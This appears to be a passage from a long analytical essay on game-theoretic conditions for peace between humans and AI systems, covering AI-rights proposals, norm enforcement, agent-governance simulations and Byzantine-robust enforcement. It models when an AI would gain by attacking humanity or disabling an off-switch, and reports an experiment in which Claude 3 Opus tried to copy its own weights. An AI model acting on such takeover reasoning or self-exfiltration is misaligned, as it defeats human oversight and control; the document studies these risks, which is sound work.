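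The size of the gains matters as much. Peace is the better choice if the gain from one round of trade, as a share of the prize for attacking, is greater than 1 − δ. With a gain of 3 and a prize of 5,000, that share is 0.06 percent, so δ must be above 0.9994. If each round of trade brought 30, a δ above 0.994 would be enough. The outcome here therefore depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which nobody has measured. Salib and Goldstein say that only the relationship between the payoffs matters, not their exact values, but that is right only for the first game, where attack is always better.

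The model may be too pessimistic in one respect. In the first game, two sides that leave each other alone get 3,000 each, but they lose that sum when they begin to trade. If they keep it and add the gains from trade, peace is worth more than a certain victory whenever δ is above 0.9985. At a δ of 0.999, peace is worth 6,000 and attacking is never the better choice. However, the model gives the victor only a single 5,000. If victory brought a lasting income of more than 3 per round, patience would again be no protection against attack.

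Even patient parties have to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein point out that, once trade is worth more than 5,000, the game has two equilibria, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack because each expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A side that trades while the other attacks gets 0, so it should trade only if it thinks the other is likely enough to trade too. That likelihood has to be above 91 percent if trade is worth 5,100, above 50 percent if it is worth 6,000, and above 17 percent if it is worth 10,000. Two wary parties will therefore choose trade only if it is worth a good deal more than attack.

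To build this trust, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. Humans could dominate weak systems, so giving them rights means giving up an advantage, which is better evidence of good faith than a promise. They also say this would be safe because humans would unite to override the rights after a frightening incident. But that makes the rights weaker evidence of good faith, because AI systems that played no part in the incident would lose their rights too, and any system able to plan could foresee this. A rule that took rights only from the offenders would be more credible, but humans would have to follow it when they were most afraid.

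### When one side is growing stronger

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the losses from war with a simple case. If fighting destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect to get 40 percent of the original total by fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that rational states nearly always have such a bargain available. He argued that they sometimes fight anyway, mainly because they have private information about their strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain.

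The lack of trust is a commitment problem, and it is worst when power is shifting. A party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to use that strength. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive wars, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that change future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis.

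Suppose the world's resources yield 100 in this decade and 100 in the next, and a war destroys 20 percent of the yield from then on. Humans would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war now. By the next decade, the AIs will be strong enough to reverse those odds.

If humans attack now, they have a 90 percent chance of getting 80 in each of the two decades, which is worth 144 in total. If they wait, the AIs will be able to expect 72 from a war in the next decade and will accept nothing less, which leaves humans at most 28. Even if the AIs gave up the entire 100 in this decade, humans would get only 128 in total, so they attack. Both sides would do better if humans took 150 over the two decades and the AIs took 50, since war is worth only 16 to the AIs. But the AIs would have to settle for 50 in the next decade, when they could expect 72 from a war, and humans have no reason to believe that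 they will.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap by making both sides richer. In the example, trade prevents the war only if it adds more than 16 to what humans can keep. Trade has to be worth more when the balance of power shifts faster.

Slowing the shift in power and making it visible would help. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves or reproduce. They would also deny them comprehensive privacy, because an AI system could use it to build up its abilities in secret, and ignorance about the other side's strength is a cause of war.

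A known last round is as dangerous here as in any repeated game, as Salib and Goldstein note. Suppose everyone knows trade will end on a certain date, because by then machines will do everything that humans now do for them. Even for perfectly patient parties, attacking becomes more advantageous than keeping the peace when 1,666 rounds remain. Each side can foresee this and so has reason to attack a round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every round before that.

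### Two players of similar strength

The model has one human player and one AI player. Salib and Goldstein defend treating all AIs as one player because millions of copies with identical goals, if they could coordinate, would act as a single decision-maker. Treating all humans as one player is harder to defend because, by their own account of present law, a company that shuts down a troublesome system keeps the benefit while everybody bears the risk of retaliation.

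For example, suppose that reprogramming one AI system is worth 10 to its owner but sets off a conflict that costs humanity 5,000 in lost trade. Humanity as a whole would be better off at peace, but the owner makes the decision. If he bears a thousandth of the loss, he gains 10 and loses 5, so he goes ahead.

Salib and Goldstein use a historical case to show why traders need protection from harm, and it also fits this problem. The Portuguese Inquisition singled out the richest Jewish merchants because it could seize their wealth. Portugal lost much of its commercial class, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business there. The merchants' value to the country did not protect them from an institution that profited from their ruin. States can come into conflict over AI in a similar way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to governments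 and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. Peace between humans and AI systems therefore depends partly on whether humans can restrain one another, which is a matter of enforcement.

The model also assumes the AIs are moderately powerful. Salib and Goldstein call a system low-power if humans can reliably control it and high-power if it could reliably overpower humanity. They think rights make little difference in either case, because a low-power system cannot win a war and a high-power one has no need to trade. Rights matter for systems between these two levels, when each side could hurt the other and neither could be sure of winning.

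Rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful system used its earnings to become a high-power one. Trade would then have delayed war from a time when humans might have won to a time when they would certainly lose. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they could improve their own capabilities only under human oversight. They would also have to keep records of how they used computing power. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much it helped the system towards dominance, because the breach might do no immediate damage.

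Even an imperfect off-switch would also make attack less attractive. At a discount factor of 0.999, a switch that stopped more than 40 percent of otherwise successful attacks would make trade the better choice. Destroying part of the prize would also discourage attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were about to lose, which would hurt AIs far more than people. If it reduced the prize from 5,000 to below 3,000, even certain victory would be worth less than trade. Neither device works if an AI system can disable it first, and AI systems get better at that as they become more capable.

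### What humans would have to sell

All of this assumes that humans have something the AIs want. At first humans have resources, since they own all the computers, but resources alone support peace only until the AIs have bought what they need. After that, Salib and Goldstein argue, the AIs need a reason to value human work.

People may remain better than AI systems at some jobs for a time, such as folding laundry. Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to run out eventually, so they rely on comparative advantage instead. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges 300 dollars. Alice saves 200 dollars by hiring Betty, even though Alice is twice as fast at the job.

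An AI system might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is better than humans at everything, including maintaining its own servers. If its computing power is limited, every hour of computing it uses to steer a repair robot is an hour it can't use to find primes. It does better to have people repair the servers and pay them with something it can easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine. In this case greater intelligence doesn't make humans redundant, because the more the AI can do with an hour of computing, the more it gains by leaving repairs to them.

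Alice's time is limited, but an AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. People can live without AI chips but not without energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system short of energy would do better to seize the supply and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage ensures that human work has some value, but that may be less than the value of the resources needed to keep a person alive. For example, a day of someone's work might be worth 50 to the AIs, while the energy and land that support him would be worth 20 to them in another use. Both sides gain if he works for 35. If the AIs then become much more productive, his work might be worth 80 and the same energy and land 200. His work would be more valuable than before, but the AIs would gain 120 a day if he were gone. He could still live on what he owns if the AIs respected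 his property, but they would no longer have an economic reason to respect it.

A gradual decline could end the peace well before that point. If the gain from each trade starts at 3 and falls by 0.1 percent per round, all future trades are worth 3,000 to a perfectly patient AI system, the same as if the gain had stayed at 3 and δ had been 0.999. Even a patient system could therefore attack if it expects humans to slowly become less useful.

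Humans might still gain from economic growth even if they sold little. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion essay, argues that AI systems will work harder and invent more if they can keep some of what they earn, as people did after serfdom ended. Even if AIs used half of all resources, humans would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If the economy grows by 5 percent a year with AI rights and 3 percent without them, reaching that point takes 36 years, or about 120 if AIs use nine tenths of resources. The essay proposes taxing the rich, whether human or AI, to deal with inequality, which is possible only as long as humans can collect taxes from AIs.

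### Sekatskaya's alternative

Sekatskaya thinks a superintelligent AI system's main reason to take over would be that humans can turn it off. Designers can control a system by threatening to delete it, but only if it wants to survive and they always remain better informed and physically stronger. She does not expect their advantage to last. She thinks current systems already behave as if they wanted to survive, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, given an opportunity, tried to copy its own weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of cases in one setting.

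That is why her contract would forbid deleting AI systems and give them their own weights and computing power. In return, they would pay taxes, accept legal liability and contribute to science and the economy. Humans would extend the rights and relax controls gradually, as each side proved reliable.

These two rights remove the outcome in which the AI system gets 0, but they leave the one in which it gets 5,000. Even if humans could never attack, an AI system in the first game would still be choosing between 3,000 for restraint and 5,000 for victory, and restraint would be better only if its chance of winning was below 60 percent. Sekatskaya says that a secure AI system would risk and lose too much by attempting a takeover, which in effect assumes that this chance is low. But she rejects control because humans cannot hold back a system that is faster and more intelligent than they are, and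 if she is right, those same advantages raise the system's chance of winning.

Sekatskaya has several replies. AI systems would depend on human power grids and chip factories, although she accepts that robots might eventually replace the people who run them. Other AI systems would help to suppress a rebel, which assumes that they would gain more by stopping it than joining it. An AI system might also be loyal because it shared human values. To show how such values could last, she imagines a pill that would stop people from caring about babies. Most people would refuse it, even for a reward, because they care about babies now. Similarly, an AI system that cared about humans would not choose to delete that concern. This explains why an AI system might keep good values, but not how it would get them. Sekatskaya does not want the contract to depend on such values.

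None of these replies specifies payoffs, so we cannot tell how much security or trade would be enough. Her paper has a formal supplement, which Google's Gemini model drafted in dialogue with her, but it covers only the failure of control, so the contract's stability remains a conjecture. She says that her argument does not rely on the supplement.

A right to continuity could nevertheless provide the expectation of survival that Salib and Goldstein's scheme needs. They would let an AI system sue for harm, but a deleted system cannot sue, and a system that expects to be deleted soon has few future trades to lose. If it trades once a day and expects to last a year, those trades are worth 1,095 to it, and attacking is the better choice if the chance of success is above 22 percent. If it expects to last ten years, the trades are worth 10,950, which is more than even certain victory. However, humans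 would have to keep the system running for those ten years even if a better one became available, and the conflict began because they wanted to replace it.

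## Getting the parties to enforce the rules themselves

An owner who gains 10 by provoking a conflict that leaves humanity 5,000 worse off has no reason to hold back unless somebody makes him. Without a sovereign, the other parties have to enforce the rules, and they will do so reliably only if they benefit from it.

### What repeated play can hold in place

The central result on this question is the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone published a proof. Suppose that the parties play the same game over and over with no known last round. Let mᵢ be the lowest payoff per round to which the others can hold party i when i responds as well as it can:

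mᵢ = min max uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is i's payoff, the maximum is over i's own actions aᵢ, and the minimum is over the actions a₋ᵢ of everybody else. According to the theorem, any feasible set of average payoffs that gives every party more than its mᵢ can be the outcome of an equilibrium, as long as the discount factors are close enough to 1. (With three or more parties there is a further condition, roughly that the group can punish one member without treating all the others the same way.)

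In the earlier game about seizing resources, m is 1 for both sides. Peace pays 3, so the theorem covers it. A party keeps an agreement that pays it v per round if

v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp

where d is what it gets in the round when it breaks the agreement and p is what it gets per round once the others start punishing. With v = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, δ must be at least 1/2, as before.

That threshold holds only if the others always notice a breach and know who did it. If they do so with probability q, δ has to be at least 1/(1 + q), which is 2/3 if they catch half of all breaches and 0.91 if they catch one in ten. False alarms can also end cooperation. If each round brings a 1 percent chance that A wrongly thinks B has cheated, and A then never cooperates again, cooperation lasts 100 rounds on average.

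The threat must also be credible. After a real breach, both sides would earn 3 per round if A forgave B and only 1 if A punished B, so B may count on A to forgive. In a larger group, a party that punishes by refusing to cooperate may also hurt innocent members, and anyone who missed the original breach may mistake the punisher for a cheat.

The theorem also covers bad contracts, including some that let one party exploit another. Suppose A seizes B's resources every second round and B never retaliates. A averages 4 per round and B averages 1.5. If either side deviates, both break the rule in every later round, which leaves B with 1 per round. B therefore accepts this arrangement if its δ is about 0.85 or more, so a more patient victim is easier to exploit. Cartels keep prices high with the same kind of threat.

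The folk theorem shows that rules can hold without a sovereign, but not which rules the parties will end up with. To settle on one set, they need to agree on what counts as a breach.

### A public list of wrongs

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast model this problem in *What Is Law?* (2012). A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, and there is no state to turn to. A buyer can punish the seller with a boycott, at some cost to himself, but the seller is deterred only if both buyers take part. Each buyer has his own idea of what counts as cheating, so neither can be sure that the other will join in.

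Suppose, for example, that the seller gains 5 by cheating a buyer and loses 3 from each boycott. The victim will certainly boycott him, and the other buyer will do so with probability p. The seller's expected loss is 3 + 3p, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 2/3, so he will cheat if the buyers disagree about a third or more of all cases.

Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not. It has no police, and its only role is to let each buyer know what the other is likely to do. A buyer still needs a reason to join a boycott over a wrong to somebody else. Suppose he loses 1 by joining, but if he stays out, the arrangement breaks down and he loses 2 to cheating in every later round. He then does better by joining if his discount factor δ is above 1/3.

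Several features of law follow from this need to coordinate. The classification has to be public, clear and stable, or the buyers cannot predict what the others will do. It has to be general enough to cover new kinds of conduct. It has to come from a single authority, because two that disagreed would split the boycott. And it has to be close enough to each buyer's own view of right and wrong that he would rather support it than do without it.

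This last condition gives influence only to those whose help the others need. If AI systems could deter cheats without human help, their classification could leave out wrongs against humans and still be stable.

Medieval Iceland came close to the model. From about 930 to 1262 it had courts and a lawspeaker, who recited the law at a yearly assembly, but no king or police. Whoever won a case had to carry out the judgment with the help of kin and allies. The system broke down after a few families gained control of most of the chieftaincies. A slide on monitoring in Omohundro's talk lists "enforcement by groups of entities" alongside a limit on the maximum power of individuals. Iceland's history suggests that enforcement by groups depends on such a limit.

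### Punishing those who do not punish

A buyer who joins a boycott gives something up for everyone's benefit, so he would rather leave it to others. Economists call this a second-order dilemma, because solving the first problem (cheating) creates another (shirking the work of punishment). Omohundro's answer, on his slide, is "punishing non-punishers". The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this idea in a computer simulation in 1986. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his model and ran it for far longer than he could.

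The model has 20 agents. When an agent breaks the norm, it gains 3 and each of the others loses 1. The chance that each of the others sees the breach varies from case to case, and any that see it can punish the offender. Each punishment takes 2 from the punisher and 9 from the offender. An average of one punishment for every three breaches would therefore cancel the offender's gain, and breaking the norm becomes a net loss if the offender expects more than that.

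But an agent that punishes ends up 2 points worse off than one that doesn't. After every four rounds, the simulation copies the most successful agents and removes the least successful, with occasional mutations. Agents that punish therefore tend to die out, and offenders then go unpunished. Galan and Izquierdo ran this version 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed.

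Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm of enforcing the norm. An agent that sees another let a breach pass can punish it on the same terms, losing 2 points to take away 9. Letting a breach pass saves 2 points, so an agent does worse by shirking once the number of punishers it expects exceeds 2/9. The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, each 100 generations long.

Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations. Over a million generations, however, the norm usually collapsed, because it had made agents so cautious that they risked only breaches that were very hard to see. Suppose that each agent has a 1 percent chance of seeing a certain breach and punishes whatever it sees. The offender expects 0.19 punishers, which is less than 1/3, so it gains on average from the breach. An agent that sees the breach and does nothing expects 0.18 punishers, which is less than 2/9,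 so it also gains on average by not punishing. Forgiving agents therefore have a slight advantage and multiply, and more visible breaches gradually become safe.

The result also depends on severe punishments for shirking. In a single round, an agent can gain at most 3 from a breach but can lose as much as 3,078 for failing to punish the breaches of others. Yamagishi and Takahashi observed that real people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't grumble. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for shirking and the punisher's own loss to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. This happened because a shirker still saves 2 but loses only 0.9 to each punisher, so an agent does better by shirking unless it expects more than 2.2 punishers.

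Surprisingly, the norm held in almost all runs when the gain from breaking it was raised from 3 to 10. More agents broke the norm, so there were more chances to catch those who failed to punish breaches. A real society could get the same benefit with less harm by staging breaches, as inspectors do when they send a teenager to buy alcohol, and checking which enforcers respond.

In Axelrod's model, a single trait sets how readily agents punish offenders and how readily they punish those who fail to punish offenders. Galan and Izquierdo doubted that the norm could last without this link, because agents that kept the norm but left enforcement to others would do best. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, generally supported Axelrod and found that enforcement worked better when the two tendencies could differ. The question is still open for people. Designers of AI systems could build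 the link in, but the other parties would need a way to verify it.

The penalties that Leibo and his colleagues propose for agents that deal with an outlaw are a metanorm of this kind. Refusing to deal usually harms the enforcer less than imposing a fine of the sort Axelrod modelled, because the enforcer loses one trading partner and can look for another. But it harms the enforcer a great deal if the outlaw is the only supplier of something essential.

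### How people punish

People punish more readily than Axelrod's agents do. Economists usually study such punishment with a public goods game. In the standard version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays every player 0.4 tokens, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32. A player who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute all of theirs earns 44. Players typically contribute about half their tokens at first, and contributions fall from round to round.

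In a 2002 experiment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay 1 to take 3 from another player. The free rider in the example gains 12 by giving nothing, so the others can cancel his gain by spending 4 between them. The researchers changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not expect to benefit if the offender behaved better later. Even so, 84 percent of the participants punished somebody at least once, and contributions rose.

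Punishment can lose a group more money than it brings in. In a 2008 experiment by Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, groups whose members could punish each other earned less than groups without punishment when the game lasted 10 rounds, but more when it lasted 50. In the longer game, the threat alone kept contributions high, so players seldom had to pay to punish anyone.

Some people also punish those who contribute. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities and found this antisocial punishment in all of them, though much more in some than in others. It may be revenge by free riders who assume the generous players punished them. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to under 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where people had less faith in the rule of law and were more tolerant of tax evasion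 and fare dodging. Because the power to punish did little for cooperation in some societies, a contract that simply lets every party punish every other is unreliable unless the parties already share a view of who deserves punishment.

Groups manage a shared resource better when they can talk and make their own rules. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues in which groups achieved 37 percent of the possible gains when they couldn't communicate, and 97 to 100 percent when they could talk repeatedly and had chosen their own sanctions. People also complied more with rules they had made than with identical rules that someone else had imposed.

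### Societies of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI agents. In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. They talk to one another, decide each month how much to catch, and lose everything if they overfish. Even the best models of the time kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Those models are now well out of date, but much of the later work still uses GovSim.

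Sanctions have had mixed effects. According to Ruan and Zhang, Dante's 2025 replication of Ostrom's experiments found that language-model agents reached full efficiency when they had both agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only communicate. By contrast, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that the power to sanction had no useful effect on agents in a public goods game, and that they aimed some of their sanctions at contributors. Teo tested only Qwen 2.5 models, which are small and old by current standards.

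In Teo's main experiments, the largest model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, which is consistent with the folk theorem. But it rarely cut its contribution in a known last round. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and was not working out what each round was worth. He notes that stronger models in another benchmark do defect in the last round. If he is right, cooperation among weak agents is weak evidence of how stronger agents will behave once they can calculate what each round is worth.

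*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also gives reason to worry about more capable agents. In each round of a public goods game, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to sanction one another and a group without sanctions. Models trained to reason at length became free riders. An agent that thinks harder about the game is more likely to notice that it can leave both contributing and punishing to the others.

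*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) goes further and lets agents write the law. Five agents share a GovSim fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round to avoid starving. After each catch they discuss rules, and any agent may propose a law as a short computer program. The simulation tests the program on a copy of the fishery and shows the agents a summary of its effects before they vote. A law that wins a majority stays in force and can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel a member.

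Rehm ran the game 40 times in each condition, with eight models from four companies. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. (Agents whom the others expelled do not count as having starved.)

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round, against a need of 35 | Without laws | With the agents' own laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
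| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government appears to have helped when there was enough for everybody, although the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It did almost nothing under scarcity. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group but voted them down. Proposals to expel a member named in the summary made up 17 percent of all proposals, and only 1.6 percent of these passed.

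The information on the ballot strongly affected how voters voted. When Rehm replayed votes on one law, 8 percent of voters approved it if the summary named the agent the law would expel at once, and 55 percent did if the expulsion would come only in a later crisis. Most voters in the deferred case had noticed the expulsion, since they described it in their own words. Telling voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning cut support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the agent would die cut it by only 10.

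A law on sanctions is easier to pass and looks more impartial if it is made before anyone knows whom it will affect, much like the agreement Rawls imagined. But the same delay in identifying the target also won a majority for an expulsion that voters rejected when they could see the victim. Requiring both a general law in advance and a hearing for the named offender would combine the advantages of each, though it would slow enforcement.

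In this experiment, letting agents reason at length raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 percent when the fishery was too small, and so did giving them a common treasury to start with. When a single agent could enact laws alone, survival was 15 percent. One likely reason that more reasoning helped here, unlike in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, is that a law in Rehm's fishery also binds the agent that wrote it. The simulation carries out every law automatically, so no agent has to pay for enforcement or can refuse to do it, and the second-order dilemma never arises. The software in effect plays the role of the sovereign, and the experiment tests how agents make laws when enforcement is free.

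### Splitting the work of enforcement

Ruan and Zhang propose using software as the enforcer outside the laboratory as well. In their AgentCity design, AI agents with different owners write rules and approve them by vote. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that run as written and that anyone can read. Software carries out the work under those contracts, humans judge disputes, and penalties fall on the human owner of the offending agent. This division is meant to prevent any one branch from making a rule, applying it and judging its own conduct.

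Owners put down a deposit for each agent. Cheating is unprofitable if the gain is less than the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection and by the share the judges seize. If the deposit is 1,000, the judges seize half and the system detects 40 percent of offences, any cheat worth less than 200 is unprofitable. Deterring a cheat worth 300 would require a deposit above 1,500 or better detection.

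Ruan and Zhang also provide for watching the watchers, another item on Omohundro's slide. The panel has at least five judges. A judge loses their deposit if two thirds of the panel vote against them, and judges may not rule on cases involving their own agents. The design still assumes that the agents who run elections and turn decisions into code are honest, and it has no defence if the judges are corrupt and most of the agents are hostile. It also relies on humans being able to collect from owners, so it meets Omohundro's first requirement only while human courts are strong enough to make owners pay.

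Nobody yet knows whether it works, because the main experiment was still in progress when the paper appeared in April 2026. That experiment will compare four levels of governance among 200 agents over 200 rounds. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents will join, five of them voting as a bloc. A second experiment will use up to 1,000 agents.

### How far simulated societies can be trusted

Simulations are good at exposing weaknesses. Axelrod's model showed that a power to punish is not enough to sustain a norm if punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, and its replication showed how a successful norm can decay. Researchers can also simulate two sets of rules under identical conditions, which is impossible in a real society.

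These simulations are much weaker evidence that a contract will last. Axelrod stopped his after 100 generations, and a longer run reversed his conclusion. Rehm's societies ran for only 12 rounds. Small changes in wording can also affect the results more than the institution does. Under the harshest scarcity, 91 percent of Rehm's agents voted for their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent after reading one about self-interest. An agent in such a game loses nothing when its character starves, so its votes show how a model responds to a description of danger, but may not show how it would act if its weights or its owner's money were at stake.

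Most of these societies also contain no humans. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments and models of mixed groups, in which a small share of simple programs that always cooperate can sustain cooperation among people who might otherwise cheat. A designer could use such programs as dependable enforcers. But Han and colleagues point out that most of the models treat artificial agents as independent of one another. Agents that belong to one company may act together, and a small share of them could then just as easily turn the group away from cooperation.

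### Signs that enforcement is failing

The parties to a working contract can watch for signs of trouble before it collapses. One sign is that known breaches go unpunished. To track this, the parties can multiply the share of breaches that are punished by the size of the penalty, then compare the result with the gain from a breach. With Axelrod's payoffs, deterrence fails when fewer than one breach in three is punished. A low count of recorded breaches doesn't by itself show that enforcement is working, because enforcement decays when the remaining breaches are hard to see. The parties can get a better measure by staging breaches and checking how many are punished.

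Another bad sign is that enforcers lose more than they gain. They may carry on for a while out of habit or anger, but parties that leave the work to them will do better, and others will copy those parties. This can show up early in the accounts. Ruan and Zhang calculate that under AgentCity's default settings, the treasury that pays for governance and insurance would take in 51,000 dollars a month and spend 98,700, so its human overseers would have to change the fees or the payments. A system is also in trouble if a few parties do nearly all the punishing, since the rest then depend on those few to stay honest and solvent.

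Disputes about what counts as a breach are harder to spot, because each side thinks it is upholding the rules. Parties who believe they have done nothing wrong start to be punished, and they retaliate, as the free riders may have done in Herrmann's experiments. One test is to have several parties judge the same cases separately. In the example of the seller and two buyers, deterrence fails once the chance that the second buyer agrees drops to two thirds. The results need to show who disagrees with whom. If humans agree with one another in nine cases out of ten and AI systems do too, but the two groups agree with each other in only half, each group will see the other's punishments as breaches.

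## Limiting the damage from malicious and runaway parties

An enforcer that penalises the wrong party does the same harm whether somebody bribed it or its software has a bug, and the other parties may need weeks to find out which. In both cases, the parties can protect themselves by organising enforcement so that a few bad members cannot decide the outcome, and by limiting how much damage any one party can do.

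Malice is harder to defend against than malfunction because an attacker adapts. A payment system might freeze any agent that spends more than 1,000 in a day. If a bug makes an agent spend 50,000, the system freezes it at once and somebody investigates. But a thief who knows the limit can take 999 a day and have 364,635 after a year. Stopping him requires a limit on the yearly total or unpredictable spot checks. Past failure rates are also less useful against attackers. A lock that has failed once in ten years will probably keep failing about that often, but that rate can't be used to predict how well it will resist a burglar who has studied it.

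### How many bad enforcers a group can survive

Enforcers who deter cheats only by acting together must first agree on whom to act against. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many unreliable members such a group can have and still agree. In the paper's scenario, generals camped around a city communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors and may do anything, including sending different messages to different generals. All the loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be his.

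Three generals cannot reliably coordinate if one is a traitor. The same is true of three enforcers, A, B and C, when A tells the others whether to boycott a seller. Suppose A tells B to boycott, but C reports that A told it not to. Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B cannot tell which. B has to obey A because A may be honest, and C has to do so for the same reason. If A is the liar, B boycotts the seller and C does not.

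A fourth enforcer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each follows the majority. If A honestly says "boycott" and D lies about it, B has two reports of "boycott" and one of "don't boycott", so it boycotts, and so does C. If A is the liar, the other three are honest, so they all end up with the same three messages and reach the same result.

In general, n members can agree despite f arbitrary failures if

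n ≥ 3f + 1

Ten enforcers can therefore tolerate three traitors, but nine can tolerate only two. If nine could tolerate three, then a group of three enforcers could tolerate one traitor by having each member play the parts of three of the nine, because the traitor would control only three parts. But a group of three cannot tolerate a traitor, so nine cannot tolerate three.

The result assumes that messages arrive, that missing messages can be detected and that recipients know who sent each one. A party that can pose as several others breaks the last assumption. Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier, because B and C can show each other A's contradictory orders. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with such signatures, loyal members can agree on what everyone said however many traitors there are. But if the enforcers decide cases by majority vote and most of them are traitors, the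 traitors can still decide the outcome.

### Four enforcers with one flaw

The formula counts failures regardless of cause, so it overstates the group's safety if one cause can produce many failures. Four enforcers can survive one failure, but if all four run the same AI model, an input that misleads one will probably mislead the rest, causing four failures.

In the table, each enforcer has a 5 percent chance of misjudging a case.

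| Enforcers | Failures they can survive | Chance of too many failures, if independent | Chance if all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.1% | 5% |

Adding six enforcers makes the group more than ten times safer if they fail independently, but no safer if they share every flaw. In the second case, an attacker can test a copy of the model until he finds an input that misleads it, then use that input every time, raising the failure rate from 5 percent to nearly 100 percent.

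A group of ten enforcers should therefore have no more than three running on the same model, which requires at least four models. If the group also wants to survive one unrelated failure, the maximum is two. Even different models may share flaws if their developers trained them on similar data. People make plenty of mistakes too, but often different ones from the machines, which is a good reason to keep some people on the panel.

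### Agreement among language-model agents

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave language-model agents an easier task than the generals had. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen. Hostile agents had to send everybody the same message, so they couldn't prevent agreement by sending conflicting messages, as a traitor can among three generals.

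Without any hostile agents, groups reached a valid agreement in only 41.6 percent of 600 runs. The rate fell from 46.6 percent for groups of four agents to 33.3 percent for groups of sixteen. Warning agents about possible hostile agents also reduced success, even when there were none. The better of the two models succeeded in 75.4 percent of runs when its prompt did not mention hostile agents and in 59.1 percent when the prompt said there might be some.

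The researchers then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, and the groups succeeded even less often. They usually failed because they ran out of time, and rarely because they agreed on a wrong value.

Nine agents with one traitor are well within the 3f + 1 limit, but the theorem assumes that loyal members follow the algorithm exactly, and these agents improvised. Both models were small versions of Qwen3, so current systems would probably do better. It would still be sensible to have ordinary software pass the messages and count the votes, and to use AI models only to judge the case.

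A hostile enforcer without the votes to win may still be able to stall a vote, so the contract has to specify what happens if no decision is reached in time. In the Byzantine generals problem, for example, generals who receive no order retreat by default. Enforcers might freeze the disputed action, but anyone who can stall a vote could then freeze a rival's actions, so the freeze should be short and hard to renew.

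A group can also limit the damage from a hostile minority by combining its members' scores with the median instead of the average. In the tests in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), hostile evaluators gave 100 points to every answer from a hostile agent and 0 to every honest answer. If two of five evaluators do this, and the three honest ones give a good answer 80 and a bad one 30, the bad answer wins by 58 to 48 when the scores are averaged. The good answer wins by 80 to 30 if the group uses the median, because a minority of extreme scores can't move the median outside the range of the honest ones.

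### What to cap, and who measures it

Careful voting is little use against a party that can ignore the verdict. This is why Omohundro wanted to limit the power of individuals, though he put no figure on it. A rough one follows from what the others could do about a breach. Let s be a party's share of all the resources that count in a conflict, c the fraction of their own resources that the others would actually commit against it, and k the number of units they need to overcome one of its units. They can restrain it if

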